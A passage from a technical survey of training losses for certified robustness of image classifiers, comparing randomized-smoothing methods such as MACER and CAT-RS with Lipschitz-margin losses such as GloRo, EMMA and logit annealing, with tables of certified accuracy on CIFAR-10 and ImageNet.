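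Suppose the network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 on four noisy copies of a hard input. It classifies only the first copy correctly, so p̂ = 0.25. In 74% of cases, K is one after the adjustment in step 2, and the network trains only on that copy. L_low is then 0.36/4 = 0.09, while Gaussian training on all four copies would give a loss of 1.47. The gradients with respect to the correct class's score, summed over the copies, are 0.075 for CAT-RS and 0.66 for Gaussian training. CAT-RS therefore trains about a ninth as strongly on this input as Gaussian training does, and ignores the copies that the network gets wrong.

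Sun and colleagues compared the gradients from easy and hard inputs in trained CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5. With CAT-RS, the average gradient from easy inputs was 4.3 times as large as the average from hard ones. With SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, the two averages were about equal.

### Which parts of CAT-RS matter

Jeong, Kim and Shin removed parts of the loss in turn, using a ResNet-20 at σ = 0.5 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

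| Loss | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.523 | 66.2% |
| L_low only | 0.508 | 67.0% |
| L_high only | 0.685 | 55.2% |
| Gaussian training + L_high on every input | 0.694 | 62.4% |
| L_low + L_high on every input | 0.706 | 59.7% |
| Full CAT-RS | 0.710 | 57.7% |

Nearly all the gain in radius comes from the search for the worst noise. Adding L_high to Gaussian training raises the radius by 0.171, while treating easy and hard inputs differently adds only another 0.016. The separate treatment is also meant to protect accuracy on hard inputs, but clean accuracy fell from 62.4% to 57.7% when Jeong, Kim and Shin added it. A difference of one or two points could be due to chance with 1,000 test images, but these results did not show the intended benefit.

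Using only the worst of the four draws also helped. Averaging the searched losses over all four lowered the radius from 0.710 to 0.694. Replacing the soft label with the true class lowered it from 0.710 to 0.701.

With the larger ResNet-110 at σ = 0.25, CAT-RS had an average certified radius of 0.562 after 25.3 hours of training, compared with 0.544 after 23.1 hours for SmoothAdv and 0.558 after 33.3 hours for SmoothMix with four noisy copies. SmoothMix with two copies reached 0.553 in 12.5 hours, about half the training time of CAT-RS.

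CAT-RS also improved accuracy on images with common kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and compression. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier's average accuracy across 15 kinds of damage was 70.1%, compared with 64.4% after Gaussian training and 63.7% after SmoothAdv.

### Searching at a fixed noise length

Sun and colleagues instead use a search that can turn a noise vector in any direction but restores its original length after every step. Gaussian noise has the same density at all vectors of equal length, so each moved vector is exactly as likely as the one it replaces. The search stops as soon as the base classifier makes an error, and it leaves noise that already causes an error unchanged. It therefore changes training mainly on easy inputs, without a separate rule for hard ones.

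The moved noise vectors are no longer a random sample, even though each is as likely as the original, because the search selects directions that cause errors. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, adding this search to Gaussian training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 32.4% to 44.3% and the average certified radius from 0.486 to 0.537. Clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.7%.

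## Margin losses for networks with a known Lipschitz constant

In a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, training can enlarge the margin M(x), which directly gives the certified radius M(x)/(√2 · L). The radius that the smoothing losses enlarge can be certified only by sampling. Most recent designs keep the Lipschitz constant of every layer, and therefore of the whole network, at or below 1.

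Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image a score of 1.0 for the correct class and 0.6 and 0.1 for two others. The margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.28. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. This image counts as a success at the first two radii, though only just at the second, and as a failure at the third.

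The simplest margin loss is a hinge penalty:

loss = max(0, √2 · L · r − M(x))

where r is the target radius. For r = 36/255 the target margin is 0.20, so the example has no penalty. For r = 0.5 the target margin is 0.71 and the penalty is 0.31. MACER's hinge has to estimate the radius from noisy copies, and it leaves out misclassified inputs because their gradients could explode. The margin is exact after one pass and the slope of this hinge never exceeds a fixed size, so it can cover misclassified inputs too.

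The hinge's drawback is that its gradient is either at full strength or zero. The gradient acts only on the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class, and it vanishes once a training image reaches the target margin, even though test images tend to have smaller margins than training images. The other losses smooth the hinge by building the target margin into cross-entropy.

### Lipschitz-margin training

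Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the target radius, and then compute ordinary cross-entropy:

loss = −ln [ exp(F_y) / (exp(F_y) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(F_j + √2 · c · L)) ]

If the correct class still has the highest score after this handicap, the network is certifiably correct at radius c. A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees this, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. An image can also be certified at a higher loss. In the example with c = 36/255, the handicap raises the loss from 0.73 to 0.84, although the image's certified radius is already larger than 36/255.

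The method works on ordinary networks, whose Lipschitz constant changes during training. Each training step updates an estimate of every layer's constant and multiplies the estimates to get L. This takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. Because L is part of the loss, gradient descent can reduce the loss by lowering L as well as by widening the margin. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not help an input that falls short of the target, because the handicap also grows tenfold.

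On a small image network, the median certified radius was 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 after Lipschitz-margin training. Much of this gain came from a tighter bound on L. In the ordinary network, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues found by searching. After Lipschitz-margin training, it was 1.4 times the steepest slope found.

The bound was harder to control in a deeper network. With a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers, the median radius was just above 0.029. Changing some layers and setting c = 0.1 raised it above 0.08 but lowered accuracy from 96% to 86%. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which has zero slope but gives every image the same scores.

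### Offset and temperature

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of each weight matrix so that no layer can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. They call these layers AOL. With L fixed, they train the network with

loss = t · CE(softmax((F − u · e_y)/t), y)

where e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The offset u handicaps the correct class. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so subtracting u from the correct score has the same effect as adding u to all the others. With u = √2 · c · L and t = 1, this is Lipschitz-margin training.

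The new setting is the temperature t. A network with L = 1 cannot become more confident by scaling up its scores, as an ordinary network can. In the example, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.48 at temperature 1 and 0.81 at temperature 0.25. The factor t in front of the loss cancels the division by t in the gradient, so the gradient with respect to the correct score never exceeds 1.

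At temperature 0.25, the example has these losses:

- without an offset: 0.25 · ln(1 + e^(−1.6) + e^(−3.6)) = 0.05
- with an offset of 0.20, for radius 36/255: 0.25 · ln(1 + e^(−0.80) + e^(−2.80)) = 0.10

The offset doubles the loss and raises the gradient on the correct score from 0.19 to 0.34, even though the image has passed the target and the hinge would be zero. As t approaches zero, the offset loss approaches the hinge, and at any t it exceeds the hinge by at most t times the logarithm of the number of classes. The offset therefore sets the target margin, and the temperature t sets how far beyond the target the loss keeps rewarding a wider margin.

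Prach and Lampert normally use u = √2 and t = 1/4, which sets the target radius at 1. They also trained their smallest network on CIFAR-10 with other values, changing u and t in proportion:

| Target radius (u/√2) | t | Clean accuracy | r = 36/255 | r = 72/255 | r = 108/255 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
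| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Raising the target radius from 1/4 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 7 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 15 points. Raising it to 4 lowers clean accuracy by another 11 points and improves certified accuracy only at radius 1. At a target of 16, every figure in the table is lower than at 4.

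The best target was always well above the radius being tested. For example, a target of 1 gave the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, less than half the target. The targets are a factor of four apart, so the best ratio is uncertain, but a target equal to the test radius would probably be too low.

Because u and t changed together, the table does not separate their effects. Multiplying both by k is equivalent, apart from an overall factor, to dividing the network's scores by k instead. The first and last rows therefore correspond to the standard loss on networks with Lipschitz constants of 16 and 1/16, respectively. Brau and colleagues attribute better certified accuracy at large radii, and a larger drop in clean accuracy, to higher temperatures. This sweep is consistent with that, but the offset could cause much of the effect.

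### An extra class for uncertified inputs

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduces GloRo, which adds a class ⊥, meaning "not certified", so that robustness can be defined over the whole input space. No useful classifier can give the same answer at every pair of nearby points, because two points on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. With the extra class, the classifier can answer ⊥ near the boundary and keep regions with different ordinary answers at least ε apart.

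In the form that Brau and colleagues give, the score of the extra class is

F_⊥ = (second-highest score) + √2 · L · ε

The network outputs ⊥ exactly when its highest ordinary score does not exceed F_⊥, which means the margin certificate does not reach radius ε. Training applies cross-entropy to all the scores, including F_⊥. The label is never ⊥, so training lowers the probability of ⊥ by widening the top score's margin over the runner-up.

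In the example with ε = 36/255, F_⊥ is 0.80, which is below the highest class score of 1.0, so the network returns the correct class. With ε = 0.5, F_⊥ is 1.31 and the network returns ⊥. At temperature 1, adding ⊥ as an extra class for ε = 36/255 raises the cross-entropy from 0.73 to 1.06.

Lipschitz-margin training raises the scores of all the wrong classes (999 of them on ImageNet), while GloRo leaves those scores unchanged and adds one new competing class. In both cases the target radius enters the loss through √2 · L, so an error in L affects the training target as well as the certificate.

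### A separate offset for each class

A uniform offset also pushes down the scores of classes that don't limit the certified radius. In the example, the class with a score of 0.1 is 0.9 behind the correct class, enough for a radius of 0.64, and only the class at 0.6 limits the certificate. Yet with an offset of 0.20 at temperature 1, the class at 0.1 receives 38% of the total gradient on the wrong classes' scores. At temperature 0.25 its share is 12%, so a low temperature already directs most of the training at the highest-scoring wrong class.

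EMMA, a loss that Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a vector of offsets instead:

loss = −ln [ exp(F_y) / (exp(F_y) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(F_j + m_j)) ]

Here m_j is the offset for wrong class j, and training recalculates the offsets from each image's current scores. According to Brau and colleagues, the offsets depend on the runner-up, so the loss penalizes a small radius mainly for the class that is close.

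The geometry of the last layer also gives a reason to treat classes differently. This layer computes the score for each class j from the network's internal features using a weight vector w_j. If L_sub is the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it, class y's lead over class j can shrink at a rate of at most L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖. This bound is low when w_y and w_j are similar, so a small lead over such a class can certify the same radius as a larger lead over another. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this class-by-class certificate in their experiments because it can be tighter than the one with √2 · L.

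### Logit annealing

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that a Lipschitz network has a limited capacity for margins, and that training should not spend it on images that already have plenty. Their argument is directed against an earlier loss by Singla and colleagues:

loss = cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M(x))

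The margin reward has no target value at which it stops growing. Its gradient jumps from zero when an image becomes correctly classified, which Lai and colleagues link to unstable training. They add that the gradient grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the gradient with respect to the score stays at γ. The reward still dominates on easy images, because the cross-entropy gradient there is close to zero.

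Logit annealing keeps the offset and temperature and multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes confident:

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · ln p

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by T. The default settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5, so the target radius is about 1.4. With β = 0 the loss is the same as the one by Prach and Lampert.

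The effect is clearest in the gradient with respect to the correct class's score. For two classes with the default T and ξ, the sizes are:

| Margin | Certified radius | Gradient with β = 0 | Gradient with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Annealing strengthens training on small margins and almost stops it at the target. A low temperature would also stop training near the target, but it would keep the gradient close to 1 until just before that point. Annealing reduces the gradient gradually, starting at a margin of about 1.

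Lai and colleagues support the idea of limited capacity with a theorem that the average margin loss over the training set is at least the error rate on new data minus a term that grows with the network's complexity. They bound the complexity using L. However, with L = 1 and a loss that reaches zero at a margin of 1, the bound on complexity equals the average length of an image vector, about 28 for a CIFAR image of medium brightness. The resulting lower limit is far below zero, so it rules out no possible value of the margin loss, which lies between 0 and 1.

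Their measurements are better evidence. No training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased the reward γ. Margins must have some limit in any case, because certified balls with different predictions cannot overlap.

### How much logit annealing helps

Lai and colleagues compared the loss with plain cross-entropy on a small Lipschitz network. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

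| Dataset and loss | Clean accuracy | r = 36/255 | r = 72/255 | r = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100, logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
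| Tiny-ImageNet, logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Certified accuracy rose at every radius, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that the loss is more effective on larger datasets. That is true of clean accuracy, which fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but the gain in certified accuracy at radius 108/255 was largest on CIFAR-10.

The improvement was smaller compared with the unlimited margin reward. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 0 to 1.1 points across nine combinations of layer type and network width on CIFAR-100.

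The distribution of certified radii on CIFAR-100 shows where the losses differ:

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| Cross-entropy with margin reward | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

These figures must cover only correctly classified images, since the median over all images would be well below 0.2. Positive skewness means that a few images have much larger radii than the rest. The margin reward raised the median but also lengthened this tail. Logit annealing raised the median and shortened the tail, as the annealing factor should, but the median was only 0.009 higher than with the margin reward.

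It is less clear whether the annealing factor itself causes the improvement, because logit annealing also differs from plain cross-entropy in its offset and temperature. Lai and colleagues tested β at 1, 3, 5 and 7 on CIFAR-100 but did not report β = 0, which would have isolated the factor's effect. Strengthening the annealing by raising β from 1 to 7 barely changed certified accuracy at radius 36/255, which stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%, and lowered it from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255.

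Lai and colleagues combined logit annealing with EMMA in larger networks. On ImageNet, changing only the loss of LiResNet raised clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7%. On CIFAR-10, the larger version of their own network, BRONet, gained 0.4 points of certified accuracy at 36/255 but lost 0.5 at 108/255, while the smaller version gained 0.8 and lost 2.0 at the same radii. They acknowledge that results at large radii are less consistent and that they tuned the settings on a different, smaller network.

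### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Their layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and a special update rule keeps the matrices orthogonal during training. The loss is EMMA, so the gains over earlier work come mainly from the architecture and its size. On CIFAR-10 the results compare as follows:

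| Network | Clean accuracy | r = 36/255 | r = 72/255 | r = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, largest version | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet with logit annealing | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

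Among networks trained without extra data, the AOL network from 2022 still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255. It was trained with a loss set for a radius of 1, and its clean accuracy is 10 to 13 points lower than the newer networks'. A network's rank at one radius therefore depends as much on the radius chosen for its loss as on the quality of the network.

The larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding images from a generative model removed the problem. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Architecture changes and extra data have both produced larger gains than switching margin losses, without requiring a new loss.

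On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two test radii and set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The network for radius 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. The network for radius 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

Smoothing remains well ahead at the larger radius. The best SmoothAdv model had a certified accuracy of 45% at radius 1.0 on ImageNet, 23 points higher. That figure comes from a small test sample, but the sample's size could not account for the gap.

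### Errors in the Lipschitz constant

The reference implementation of GloRo, a published certifier, wrongly certified a handwritten-digit model as robust. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues discovered its flaws while building a certifier whose code they could formally verify.

In other designs, the true Lipschitz constant may exceed the assumed one. LOT, a type of orthogonal layer, approximates its weights iteratively. Lai and colleagues found that with a common random initialisation, LOT's matrices were still not orthogonal after 50 iterations. LipNeXt approximates each update with a short series, trains in low-precision arithmetic and restores exact orthogonality once per epoch. Brau and colleagues point out that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

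An attack can sometimes expose such errors. When Lai and colleagues attacked the smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, its accuracy was 62.6%, above its certified accuracy of 40.4%, which is consistent with a valid certificate. The remaining 22% of images withstood the attack, but their certified radius was below 108/255, so their robustness at that radius is unknown.

### Combining a Lipschitz network with noise

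Some designs control the Lipschitz constant and also use Gaussian noise. Whether they give a certificate depends on what happens at test time:

| Design | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Margin loss, with a valid upper limit on L | Certificate from one pass |
| Lipschitz control, with votes over Gaussian noise at test time | Certificate at the chosen confidence level |
| Noise in training only, with no usable limit on L | None; attacks can only measure robustness |
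| Penalty on the layers' constants, with no usable limit on L | None; attacks can only measure robustness |

The smoothing certificate does not need L, but a small L makes the votes more consistent. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a function with Lipschitz constant K has a standard deviation of at most Kσ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The margin's Lipschitz constant is at most √2 · L, so with L = 1 and σ = 0.25, the margin's standard deviation is at most about 0.35.

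This leads to a lower limit on the smoothed radius. Let m be the median margin over the noise, and suppose it is positive. Half of the noisy copies have a margin of at least m, and the margin stays positive at any point closer than m/(√2 · L) to one of them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, these points account for a share of the noise of at least

p_A ≥ Φ(m / (√2 · L · σ))

Substituting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) cancels σ and leaves

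R ≥ m / (√2 · L)

This is the Lipschitz certificate with the median noisy margin in place of the clean one. For m = 0.4, L = 1 and σ = 0.25, noisy accuracy is at least 0.87 and the radius is at least 0.28. If the margin varies less than the bound L implies, the smoothed radius is larger. Smoothing can therefore compensate for a loose bound on L, but it requires sampling, and noise usually lowers the typical margin.

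Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2024) study the same three quantities in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*. They certify with average probabilities and a Bernstein inequality, whose correction for sampling error shrinks when the probabilities vary less. A lower Lipschitz constant reduces that variation. They also change how the network turns scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a lower temperature widens the gap between the classes, but halving the temperature also doubles the Lipschitz constant of the scaled scores and quadruples the limit on their variance. The best temperature balances the wider gap against the larger sampling correction. Because the method still averages over noise at test time, its certificate holds with a chosen probability, as in ordinary smoothing.

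A penalty on the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector) also makes a network less steep. Used alone, it does little for the margin. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared it with Lipschitz-margin training on the house-number images by attacking both networks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack size 0.2 | Attack size 0.5 | Attack size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
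| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The spectral-norm penalty was no better than ordinary weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that the penalty did not enlarge margins, and that normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, cancelled its effect on the weights. These figures all measure accuracy under one attack, so a stronger attack could lower them. The Lipschitz-margin network's certified radii were much smaller, with a median of about 0.03.

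### Margins between features

A loss can also demand a wide margin in feature space, where the last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries. The distance from an image's features to the boundary between classes y and j is

(F_y − F_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

Dividing this distance by L_sub, the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers, gives a certified radius for the image. If the smallest such distance is 0.5 and L_sub is 1, the radius is 0.5. For ordinary deep networks, the available upper bounds on L_sub are so loose that the same distance gives a certified radius close to zero.

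Adding noise to the features during training may make the last layer more tolerant of small shifts, but it does not limit how far a change to the image can move the features. To certify a radius with this noise, the network must also add it at test time. Taking a vote over predictions from features with Gaussian noise certifies a feature distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and dividing by L_sub gives a radius in the input. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and L_sub = 2, that radius is 0.32. Without a valid limit on L_sub, a feature-space margin loss with noise can therefore improve accuracy under attack, but it cannot certify a radius unless the network also adds noise to the image and certifies by ordinary smoothing.

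## How the settings trade clean accuracy against certified radius

The noise level σ fixes the largest radius that sampling can certify. Below that limit, the other loss settings determine how much clean accuracy the smoothed classifier gives up for larger radii. In the fullest set of published tests, Zhai and colleagues trained MACER on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 and changed one setting at a time.

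Jeong and Shin found that these figures come from only 500 test images. On all 10,000, the main network at σ = 0.5 has an average certified radius of 0.691 instead of 0.726. Comparisons between settings are more reliable than the absolute values, because each network was presumably tested on the same 500 images.

### Weight of the hinge penalty

The weight λ multiplies MACER's hinge penalty on the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, with 16 noisy copies per image, the results were:

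| λ | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 44% | 21% | 6% | 0.515 |
| 1 | 68% | 52% | 33% | 15% | 0.662 |
| 2 | 70% | 53% | 36% | 18% | 0.709 |
| 4 | 66% | 53% | 37% | 19% | 0.726 |
| 8 | 62% | 50% | 37% | 21% | 0.700 |
| 16 | 60% | 51% | 36% | 21% | 0.711 |

A small weight λ gives most of the benefit and barely lowers clean accuracy. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increases certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 12 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1 point. Raising it from 4 to 16 lowers clean accuracy by 6 points, but increases certified accuracy at radius 1.5 by only 2 points and does not improve the average certified radius.

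The same λ is a stronger penalty at higher noise. MACER multiplies the shortfall in the lead, measured on the inverse-normal scale, by λσ/2, so λ = 4 at σ = 0.5 has the same strength as λ = 8 at σ = 0.25. Keeping λσ constant is a reasonable first guess when σ changes, but the penalty may still be too strong at high noise. On Fashion-MNIST, Jeong, Kim and Shin used λ = 16 at σ = 0.25 but had to lower it to 8 at σ = 0.5 and to 2 at σ = 1.0 to keep training stable.

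### What the hinge adds

MACER differs from ordinary Gaussian training in more than the hinge. It uses 16 noisy copies per image instead of one, and Zhai and colleagues ran it for 440 passes through the data instead of 150. The runs with λ = 0 keep these changes and remove the hinge. Each cell gives the average certified radius, followed by clean accuracy:

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
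| Gaussian training, one copy | 0.416, 75% | 0.491, 65% |
| MACER without the hinge (λ = 0) | 0.488, 82% | 0.515, 69% |
| MACER with the hinge (λ = 12 and λ = 4) | 0.556, 81% | 0.726, 66% |

At σ = 0.5, the hinge accounts for 0.211 of the 0.235 total gain in average radius. At σ = 0.25, it adds 0.068, slightly less than the 0.072 from the other changes.

A likely reason is that low noise leaves less room for improvement. Without the hinge, the images that the σ = 0.25 network classifies correctly already have a mean radius of 0.60, which is 63% of the maximum that sampling can certify. At σ = 0.5, the mean is 0.75, or 39% of the maximum.

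MACER's clean accuracy is slightly lower with the hinge than without it, so the hinge does not explain the higher clean accuracy. Much of that improvement seems to come from longer training. When Zhai and colleagues ran full MACER for only 150 passes, clean accuracy was 76% at σ = 0.25, close to Gaussian training, and 62% at σ = 0.5, below Gaussian training. The average radius was 0.531 and 0.712, respectively, so most of the gain in radius remained.

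Nobody has fully separated the effect of extra copies from that of longer training, because Zhai and colleagues did not report a short run with λ = 0. Extending full MACER from 150 to 440 passes added 0.025 to the average radius at σ = 0.25. If longer training helps as much without the hinge, it explains about a third of the 0.072 gain, and the rest would come mainly from the extra copies. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Gaussian training with four copies reached an average radius of 0.486, almost the same as MACER without the hinge.

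### Target margin

The target margin γ sets the lead at which the hinge penalty stops, which corresponds to a radius of γσ/2. Zhai and colleagues varied γ with λ fixed at 12, three times the best value they had found for σ = 0.5, so clean accuracy is already low at the standard γ = 8:

| γ | Target radius | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
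| 2 | 0.5 | 70% | 49% | 23% | 6% | 0.549 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 68% | 53% | 34% | 15% | 0.676 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 65% | 51% | 35% | 20% | 0.706 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 60% | 50% | 38% | 23% | 0.712 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 56% | 48% | 38% | 26% | 0.712 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 57% | 47% | 34% | 24% | 0.695 |

A small γ removes the reward for large radii and also lowers certified accuracy at the target radius itself. With a target of 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 49%, compared with 53% for a target of 1.0. The best target in this table is about twice the test radius. Prach and Lampert also got better results for Lipschitz networks with targets well above the test radius.

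The rough estimate from 16 copies helps explain this. At γ = 2 with two classes, the penalty is zero once the average probability of the correct class exceeds 0.84. If every copy is clearly right or clearly wrong, 14 correct copies out of 16 are enough. An image whose true radius equals the target gets no penalty in about half of the training steps, and an image somewhat below the target still gets none in many of them.

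At γ = 4, the penalty reaches zero only if all 16 copies are classified correctly. Since no more copies can be required, a higher γ requires more confidence on each one. With two classes, the score lead needed on every copy rises from 0.65 at γ = 8 to 2.2 at γ = 16, although the certificate depends only on vote counts.

At σ = 0.25, γ = 2 gave an average radius of 0.455, compared with 0.488 with no hinge. Over the ranges Zhai and colleagues tested, γ changed clean accuracy at least as much as λ did at both noise levels, although they describe γ as the weaker control.

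### Number of noisy copies

MACER estimates each image's radius from k noisy copies. With λ = 12 and γ = 8, the effect of k was:

| k | σ = 0.25: clean accuracy | σ = 0.25: average radius | σ = 0.5: clean accuracy | σ = 0.5: r = 1.5 | σ = 0.5: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0.448 | 36% | 5% | 0.306 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.519 | 60% | 13% | 0.589 |
| 4 | 79% | 0.517 | 60% | 18% | 0.665 |
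| 8 | 78% | 0.538 | 61% | 22% | 0.699 |
| 16 | 81% | 0.556 | 60% | 23% | 0.712 |

Increasing the number of copies, k, beyond two enlarges the certified radius without lowering clean accuracy, but training time grows roughly in proportion to k. At σ = 0.5, going from 8 copies to 16 adds only 0.013 to the average radius.

With one copy at σ = 0.5, MACER is far worse than Gaussian training, which had an average radius of 0.491. This is probably because the penalty applies only if the average prediction is correct. Suppose the network classifies 60% of an image's noisy copies correctly. With 16 copies, the average is usually correct, so the penalty also trains the network on wrong copies close to the decision boundary. With one copy, the penalty applies in 60% of training steps, always to a copy that is already correct. In the other 40%, when the copy is wrong, only cross-entropy applies.

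For two classes at these settings, the penalty's gradient with respect to the correct class's score is also about 60 on a barely correct copy, while the cross-entropy gradient on a wrong copy cannot exceed 1. Training therefore makes the network more confident on copies it already classifies correctly and does little to correct the others. At σ = 0.25 the penalty is half as strong, and training with one copy still gives a slightly larger average radius than Gaussian training.

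A smaller λ is probably better when training uses fewer noisy copies of each input. Zhai and colleagues used only two copies on ImageNet, and they also chose smaller values of λ there than on CIFAR-10.

### Sharpness of the softmax

The inverse temperature β controls how closely the probabilities in the hinge penalty resemble yes-or-no votes. With λ = 12, γ = 8 and k = 16:

| β | σ = 0.25: average radius | σ = 0.5: clean accuracy | σ = 0.5: r = 1.5 | σ = 0.5: average radius |
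|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.513 | 67% | 19% | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 63% | 22% | 0.719 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 60% | 22% | 0.703 |
| 8 | 0.541 | 60% | 24% | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.556 | 60% | 23% | 0.712 |
| 32 | 0.549 | 59% | 23% | 0.705 |
| 64 | 0.517 | 45% | 21% | 0.579 |

β hardly matters between 4 and 32. At 64, a copy with a score lead of only 0.1 has a probability of 0.998, so almost all of the penalty's gradient comes from the few copies very close to the boundary, where the gradient is very strong.

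At β = 1, the penalty is much gentler near the boundary, and the result at σ = 0.5 resembles that of a smaller λ. Clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 1.5 are within one percentage point of those for β = 16 and λ = 4. There is little reason to tune β separately when already tuning λ.

### The same trade-off in other losses

Other noise-based losses behave similarly. The next table compares a mild and a strong setting of four of them on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The last, from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), is for pretrained classifiers. It removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, then fine-tunes the classifier on the cleaned copies with a loss similar to CAT-RS. The networks differ between losses, so only rows for the same loss are comparable.

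| Loss | Setting | Clean accuracy | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | ε = 1, 8 copies | 64.4% | 33.6% | 21.8% | 0.689 |
| SmoothAdv | ε = 2, 2 copies | 53.1% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 |
| Consistency | λ = 10 | 64.8% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 0.725 |
| Consistency | λ = 20 | 59.0% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 |
| CAT-RS | M = 2 | 61.2% | 32.8% | 21.9% | 0.684 |
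| CAT-RS | M = 8 | 54.7% | 36.4% | 25.9% | 0.697 |
| Denoised fine-tuning | λ = 0.5 | 75.7% | 39.5% | 22.8% | 0.786 |
| Denoised fine-tuning | λ = 8 | 68.6% | 41.5% | 28.5% | 0.823 |

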